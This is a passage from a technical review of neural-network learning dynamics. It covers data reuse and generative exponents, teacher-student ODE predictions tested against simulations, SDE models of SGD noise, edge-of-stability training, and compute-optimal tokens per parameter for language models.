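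The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It is at most 2 for polynomial targets. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one direction to small generalization error with about N examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that a target with generative exponent k* > 2 needs at most about N^(k*−1) examples. Unlike ordinary training, their algorithm trains the hidden layer first, on batches that it reuses, and then the output layer, and it uses specially chosen polynomial activations for the hidden units. The theorem of Dandi and colleagues covers plain gradient descent, but it guarantees only a non-zero overlap after two steps, for a suitable learning rate and an analytic activation function whose derivatives at zero are all non-zero. The condition on the derivatives matters because a zero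 third derivative would remove the cubed label from the expansion above.

*Repetita Iuvant* (2024) obtains a similar gain by processing every example twice in a row, and describes the same phenomenon in standard SGD over several passes. Fan and Wang confirm the latter with their equations. If the generative exponent is 1 and the activation function is suitable, the overlap becomes non-zero within any fixed fraction of a pass, however small ρ is. When the information exponent is 2 or more, the overlap grows at first as the square of the time, because it depends on examples already used twice.

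The gain from reusing examples depends on the learning rate. The cubed label has a coefficient of order η², while the ordinary signal for x³ − 3x near a random start is of order 1/N. By this comparison, the cubed label dominates only if η is well above 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. *From Information to Generative Exponent* proves a similar transition when each batch is used for two steps. As the learning rate of the first step falls, the number of examples needed rises from the value set by the generative exponent to the value for online learning.

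The effect of taking many small steps on the same data is less clear. The shifts of δ/ρ that build up over many passes do not depend on η, and Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on the training error to learn the extra directions too. But the best proven bounds for full-batch gradient flow with the squared loss depend on the information exponent, according to *From Information to Generative Exponent*.

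Labels can also be transformed without repeating examples. One-pass SGD achieves the same gain with a modified loss function, as does a scheme that updates the output weights before the hidden weights at each step. The two-step results therefore show a weakness of the squared loss in online learning more than a benefit of reusing data.

### Even targets

The transformation does not help with even targets such as z² or the fourth Hermite polynomial. Any function of an even label is also even in z, so its average product with z is zero and the exponent stays at 2 or more. In simulations by Dandi and colleagues, neither fresh nor reused batches gave any overlap for the fourth Hermite polynomial after a few steps.

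Many passes can still help. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* compares the two methods for the target z², where online learning needs about N log N examples. But if the loss is based on the correlation between output and label and the student's weight vector is kept at length one, full-batch gradient flow has no advantage, because it converges to the leading eigenvector of the sum of y ξξᵀ over the training set. The teacher's direction contributes an eigenvalue proportional to P, but the single example with the largest label contributes about N log P, which is larger unless P is at least of order N log N.

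Truncating the square at a fixed value, in both teacher and student, bounds the labels. The full-batch method then succeeds with a number of examples proportional to N, while online learning still needs N log N. With the squared loss and small initial weights, full-batch gradient descent recovers the teacher exactly from a number of examples proportional to N, in about log N steps. The gain here comes from reusing data, but it is only a factor of log N.

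Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculated how many examples per input a standard network needs. They found that full-batch gradient descent on a two-layer network cannot learn such hard directions in any fixed number of steps. Whether it learns them later depends on the curvature of the training error after this early phase. If ρ exceeds a threshold, the error curves downward along a direction that overlaps with the hard ones, and the student can follow it over a number of steps that grows as log N.

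For the target z² and one unit with a smooth, ReLU-like activation (GELU), the threshold is about 6 examples per input, which agreed with simulations at up to 4,000 inputs. The best known efficient algorithm needs 0.5 examples per input. Online learning has no fixed threshold, because the number of examples it needs per input grows with log N. The curvature calculation is rigorous, but its link to the later stage of training relies on a heuristic argument and simulations.

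In a run with N = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per input, the training error fell while the test error stayed near its initial value, and the student learned the teacher's direction only later. This delayed generalization is called grokking. It cannot occur in online learning, which has no fixed training set to memorize.

### Where the one-pass equations still work

If training shuffles the examples and uses each one once per pass, the first pass is exactly online learning, and the one-pass equations hold up to α = ρ. If training instead picks examples at random with replacement, the equations hold approximately while α is much smaller than ρ.

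The one-pass equations can also describe the whole run for the linear student with noisy labels if ηρ is large. One pass advances the rescaled time ηα by ηρ, so when ηρ is large the student converges before repeats become common. A large ηρ also makes the least-squares error, about σ²/ρ, small compared with the noise floor of about ησ²/2. With 100 examples per weight, the final error is 18% above the one-pass prediction at ηρ = 10 and three times the prediction at ηρ = 1.

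Near a symmetric start, even a few repeats can matter. For x³ − 3x with P proportional to N, the overlap stays at zero for any fixed α in the one-pass equations, but it grows from the start of training in Fan and Wang's equations. When examples are picked at random, repeats make up only about 5% of the updates in the first tenth of a pass, yet they produce all of the overlap in the large-N limit.

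## Simulations and practical networks

The theorems for one-pass learning guarantee that the differential equations become exact as the number of inputs N grows, but they do not give the accuracy for a network of a particular size. Simulations measure that accuracy for student networks trained on fresh Gaussian inputs. For practical networks, which have many layers and learn from real data, the evidence is about looser continuous-time models and simple counts of examples per weight.

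### Single runs against the equations

The most direct test is to train one student once and plot its error over the solution of the equations. Goldt and colleagues did this with N = 784 inputs, M = 4 teacher units, η = 0.2 and students of several widths. The single runs followed the curves very closely, both along the plateau and through the steep drop that begins when each student unit specializes in one teacher unit.

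With N = 784 inputs and η = 1, the linear student's error varies around its average from run to run by 5% after N examples and by 23% after 20N. A single run at this size can therefore confirm the shape and timing of a learning curve, but it is unlikely to reveal a 10% error in the curve's height.

The ICLR Blogposts tutorial repeated the experiment with new code, again with N = 784 and M = 4, and compared the overlaps as well as the error. It started the equations from each student's actual initial weights. The simulated R, Q and output weights stayed almost perfectly aligned with the predicted ones, except for small dips where the error fell fastest. The tutorial attributes these dips to fluctuations in a finite network.

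Such gaps are easiest to see on the steep part of the curve, because small deviations change when the plateau ends, and a shift in time is invisible where the curve is flat. With three hidden units and a thousand inputs, for example, if the differences between the hidden units are 10% larger than predicted, the plateau ends about two units of rescaled time early, out of roughly 75.

Simulations are also the main evidence for the final errors, which no theorem for a fixed learning time covers. For a student with K ≥ M units, erf activation and a small learning rate, Goldt and colleagues derived a final error of

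ε = (ησ²/2π) (K − M + M/√3)

At η = 0.05 and M = 4, the noise floor is 0.018σ² for a student with four units and 0.050σ² for one with eight. For linear units it is ησ²K/(4 − 2ηK), which diverges at ηK = 2 and reduces to the noise floor of the linear student when K = 1. Single runs with 784 inputs and noise of σ = 0.01 agreed with the theory for both kinds of unit.

Students that also train their output weights were harder to predict. In theory, their final error falls as K grows, because several student units can learn the same teacher unit and average out each other's noise. In the simulations, large students could get stuck on a long plateau with their units unevenly divided among the teacher units. The error there is only slightly above the final error, so the force driving the student away is weak, and a run of limited length may not reach the predicted error.

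In one check, Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits and kept everything else the same. The final error rose with the number of surplus units along the same curve as before. However, the labels still came from a teacher network rather than from MNIST.

### Few inputs and very many hidden units

With a small learning rate, N does not have to be large, as the runs with few inputs at η = 0.05 showed. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* also followed the individual hidden units of a ten-unit student as it learned from a two-unit teacher at this rate. All ten units first turned to a direction midway between the two teacher vectors and then split evenly into two groups. The equations closely matched the simulated paths.

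The simplified equations for wide networks also depend on N being large. They leave out the small overlaps between the parts of the student's vectors that lie outside the span of the teacher's vectors. For units that square their input, this makes the calculated error too low by about q²/(N − M), where q is the typical squared length of those parts and M is the number of teacher units. With five inputs and a two-unit teacher, the shortfall is q²/3, so the calculated error is wrong even before training starts, however wide the student is. With a thousand inputs and a five-unit teacher, the shortfall is only about 0.001q², and simulations of that size agreed with the simplified equations apart from finite-size deviations.

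Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, found a further complication when the width grows in proportion to N. They trained a student with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units on 2,000 fresh examples whose labels depended on a single direction. They measured the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the parts of the student's weight vectors perpendicular to that direction. It started near 4 and would have stayed there if these parts had remained purely random. Over five runs, it was 63.3 ± 1.6 at the end of training.

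The large eigenvalue appears because every example moves all the hidden units along the same input, by amounts that depend on the same label. The moves therefore share a pattern that adds up over the run. This does not affect the equations for a fixed number of hidden units, which track every entry of Q. But a description of a very wide network that keeps only a few averages of Q would miss the pattern, which formed after just 0.002 examples per weight. In further simulations, the student generalized better when Demir and Doğan froze the directions of the perpendicular parts.

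### Schedules computed from the equations

A computer can solve the equations much faster than it can train a network, so researchers use them to search for good training schedules. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* applies this method to the order of easy and hard training examples. The student is a single unit with two sets of N inputs, and only the first set determines the label. The irrelevant inputs are zero in the easy half of the examples and have a variance of 2 in the hard half.

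Over a run of 12N examples at a constant learning rate of η = 3, the best order was easy, hard, easy. Starting with hard examples improved the student's alignment with the teacher, while starting with easy ones kept the weights on the irrelevant inputs small. The mixed order balanced these effects. When the learning rate could also vary, starting with easy examples was best in every setting tried, and the best learning rate dropped sharply at the switch to hard examples.

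The same method yields schedules for dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. For a two-unit student learning from a one-unit teacher over 5N examples, the best schedule starts without dropout and gradually introduces it. Dropout begins earlier when the labels are noisier.

Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, used the equations to decide which examples to label. Their student is a linear classifier that receives 20N unlabelled examples and can request labels for only some of them. The training rule changes the weights only after a mistake, by an amount proportional to the size of the student's output. Examples with a very small output therefore hardly change the weights, and the student seldom misclassifies those with a very large output, so labelling either kind is of little use. The best schedule they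 found for minimizing the final error selects examples with outputs in an intermediate range that shrinks during training. The final errors in single runs with a thousand inputs matched the predictions.

In a second version, each mistake adds 1 to the loss and each label adds Δ, and the aim is to minimize the total loss. The greedy policy requests a label whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds Δ. At Δ = 0.2, a student whose weight vector is 45° from the teacher's requests labels for 60% of the examples, and this falls to 12% at 10°. With η = 2, the error falls as 1/α while the number of labels per input grows only as ln α. The numbers of labels and unlabelled examples needed to reach a given error are both still proportional to N, but the student needs far fewer labels than examples.

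Tests on real data have compared schedules with each other rather than learning curves with predictions:

- **Order of examples.** In an image-classification task with cluttered pictures, a convolutional network did better with the easy-hard-easy order than with either simple order.
- **Noise in training images.** The optimal-learning framework also covers a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Its equations took the average images and the spread of handwritten zeros and ones as input and gave a schedule for the amount of noise to add during training. A network with two hidden units then trained on 784 images of 784 pixels, and the schedule improved its reconstructions by up to 40% over constant noise.
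- **Choice of labels.** Cui and colleagues tested a threshold that shrinks as 1/α on chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia. With its one constant tuned afterwards, it compared favourably with four earlier selection rules, tuned in the same way. The constant taken directly from the theory worked less well when labels were expensive.

These results suggest that the ranking of schedules often carries over to real data. They do not test whether the equations predict a real network's error or the number of examples it needs. Nearly all the quantitative agreement comes from Gaussian inputs and teacher-generated labels, as the theory assumes. Theorems on universality and unequal input variances relax the assumption about inputs but still require teacher-generated labels.

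### Gradient noise in deep networks

For deep networks trained on real data, nobody has found a small set of overlaps whose evolution depends only on the overlaps themselves, so continuous-time models follow all the weights. They usually use a stochastic differential equation (SDE) in which the weights move down the gradient of the training loss, perturbed by Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the batch-gradient noise. One update with step size s corresponds to a time s.

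If each update averages the gradient over a batch of m examples, the noise in the update is about s/√m, where s is the step size. Over one unit of time, or 1/s updates, the noise adds up to √(s/m), so the SDE depends on the step size and the batch size only through the ratio s/m. Multiplying both by ten gives the same path in a tenth as many updates. The number of examples stays the same, because one unit of time takes m/s examples. With m = 1 and s = η/N, that is N/η examples, the earlier unit of rescaled time.

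The linear scaling rule used by practitioners raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. In 2017 Goyal, Dollár, Girshick and colleagues tested it in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* by training a 50-layer network on the ImageNet photo collection. Using the rule to raise the batch from 256 to 8,192 images changed the classification error only from 23.6% to 23.7%, provided that the learning rate started low and rose during the first few passes through the data. The error increased quickly with still larger batches.

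The linear student shows why the rule has a limit. With Gaussian inputs, exact labels and a fresh batch of m examples per step, the largest stable step size is

s = 2m/(m + N + 1)

For a thousand inputs, the largest permitted step size is 0.002 for single examples, 0.020 for batches of ten and 0.18 for batches of a hundred, so it grows almost in proportion to the batch size m. At batch sizes of 1,000 and 10,000 it is 1.0 and 1.8, whereas proportional growth would give 2 and 20. The noise in the gradient is by then smaller than the gradient, so a larger batch no longer permits a proportionally larger step.

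The SDE is hard to test directly because an accurate simulation needs a huge number of tiny steps. In 2021, Li, Malladi and Arora introduced a method that needs less computation in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. It replaces each SGD update with l updates of size s/l and increases the noise so that its total over the l updates stays the same. To do this, it combines the gradients of two batches with the weights (1 + √(2l−1))/2 and (1 − √(2l−1))/2. These weights sum to one, so the average gradient does not change, but their squares sum to l, so the noise variance is l times larger.

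As l grows, this procedure converges to the SDE. For common image classifiers, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary SGD, so the SDE captured how these networks trained and generalized. Li and colleagues also showed that the SDE and the linear scaling rule can hold only if the gradient noise is large enough compared with the average gradient. The linear student fails in the same way when m approaches N.

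Large language models are mostly trained with variants of Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Malladi, Lyu, Panigrahi and Arora showed in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) that the learning rate for such optimizers should grow as the square root of the batch size. Rules for converting between learning rates and numbers of examples therefore depend on the optimizer.

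Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, treated the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers, varying this ratio and the variance of the starting weights, and found three kinds of behaviour. Networks learned well when both quantities were moderate. If the starting weights were too large, the hidden units operated on the flat ends of the tanh curve, where gradients almost vanish, and learning stalled. If the ratio was too high, random fluctuations prevented learning.

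Park and colleagues derived approximate boundaries between these regions from an equation for the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies different directions. The boundaries agreed well with the simulations. The theory predicts whether a multilayer network can learn at given settings, but not its learning curve or how many examples it needs.

### Steps too large for gradient flow

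Gradient flow can fail to approximate gradient descent even without sampling noise. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, a step of size s multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − sλ, so the weights diverge if λ is above 2/s. In 2021, Cohen, Kaur, Li and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the curvature in successful training typically comes close to this limit or exceeds it.

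"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" (Cohen et al., 2021) reports experiments that used the gradient of the whole training set at every step, including some with small fully connected networks on 5,000 images. The largest curvature of the loss rose until it reached about 2/s, where s is the step size, and then stayed near that value. Until then, the weights stayed close to gradient flow. After that, the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods.

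The rule that the number of updates grows as one over the learning rate s is reliable only until the curvature reaches 2/s. Up to that point, halving s roughly doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same weights. After it, the smaller learning rate allows twice the curvature, so the weights take a different path and may never pass through the same points.

Averaging over the oscillations gives a smooth description again. Suppose the weights jump back and forth by a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, and let S be that curvature. Expanding the gradient to second order in x gives an extra term ½x²∇S, which does not cancel over a full oscillation because x² is always positive. The weights therefore drift toward lower curvature as well as lower loss. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), Cohen, Damian, Talwalkar and colleagues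 used this term, with x² set so that S stays at 2/s, to derive a differential equation for the average path. Its solutions accurately predicted the long-run course of training for several kinds of network, again with full-batch gradients.

Like the derivation for online learning, the method averages over fast random motion and keeps a correction from the square of that motion. The order-parameter equations are closed, but this equation still involves every weight of the network and requires the network's loss and curvature at each moment.

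For small batches, the relevant curvature is that of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano, in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), found that the average of this curvature settled near 2/s, where s is the step size, while the largest curvature of the full loss stayed lower. The same condition limits the linear student. The loss on one example has a curvature of about N along its gradient, since that is the squared length of the input. Setting N = 2/s with s = η/N gives η = 2. The expected loss has a curvature of only one in every direction and would allow a step about N times larger.

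This curvature stays constant in the linear student, so a learning rate is either stable or unstable from the start, but in deep networks the curvature can rise during training until it reaches the stability limit.

### Tokens per parameter

Language models are the large practical networks closest to online learning. Each token in their training text (a word or part of a word) provides one label, the token that follows it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that any increase in computing power should go mostly into larger models and much less into more text.

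In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues found instead that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They based this on over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, which outperformed the much larger Gopher although both used about the same amount of computation.

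| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, smallest | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3, smallest | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

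Developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per weight, especially for small models. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized only the cost of training, but a model that serves many users also costs money every time it runs, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Sardana, Portes, Doubov and Frankle included this cost in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). They trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per weight. However, training on more tokens may make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a one-billion-weight model to follow instructions. The version that had seen 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion.

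The proportional rule of 2022 looks like the rule from online learning, but it has a different origin. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with W weights and D tokens with the formula

loss = L₀ + A/W^p + B/D^q

Training takes computation proportional to W × D. Minimizing the loss while keeping this product fixed gives pA/W^p = qB/D^q, so the best D grows as W^(p/q). Tokens and weights grow in proportion only if the two exponents are equal. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You reanalysed the data and found p = 0.348 and q = 0.366, so D grows as W^0.95. The exponents were measured for language models and their training text, and the number 20 also depends on the fitted constants A and B.

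In this formula, adding weights without adding text always lowers the loss. The teacher–student theory predicts the opposite for a student that already matches its teacher, because with noisy labels each surplus weight adds error. The theory also assumes that the task grows with the network, since a teacher with more inputs has more unknown weights for the student to learn. The text that language models learn from stays the same as the models grow, and extra weights let a model capture more of it. The derivation, which counts examples in units of N, therefore gives the time scale on which a given network learns, but not how large a network to build for a given amount of text.

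One-pass theory can address that second question if the inputs have unequal variances. Suppose the variances and the target follow the power laws of Bordelon and Mori, with exponents b and a respectively, and a linear model keeps only the W strongest directions. Omitting the other directions adds an error of about W^(−(a−1)). With exact labels and a constant step size, D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D^(1/b) directions, which leaves an error of about D^(−(a−1)/b). The D that minimizes the total error for a given product WD therefore scales as W^b. With b = 2, doubling the number of weights requires four times as many examples, and the proportional rule appears only as b approaches one.

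Paquette, Paquette, Xiao and Pennington studied a more complete version of this model in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), in which the weights act on random mixtures of the input directions. They trained it with one-pass SGD and found several regimes with different optimal exponents. The regime depends on how quickly the input variances and the target's components decay, and on whether model size, SGD noise or the random mixing limits the error.
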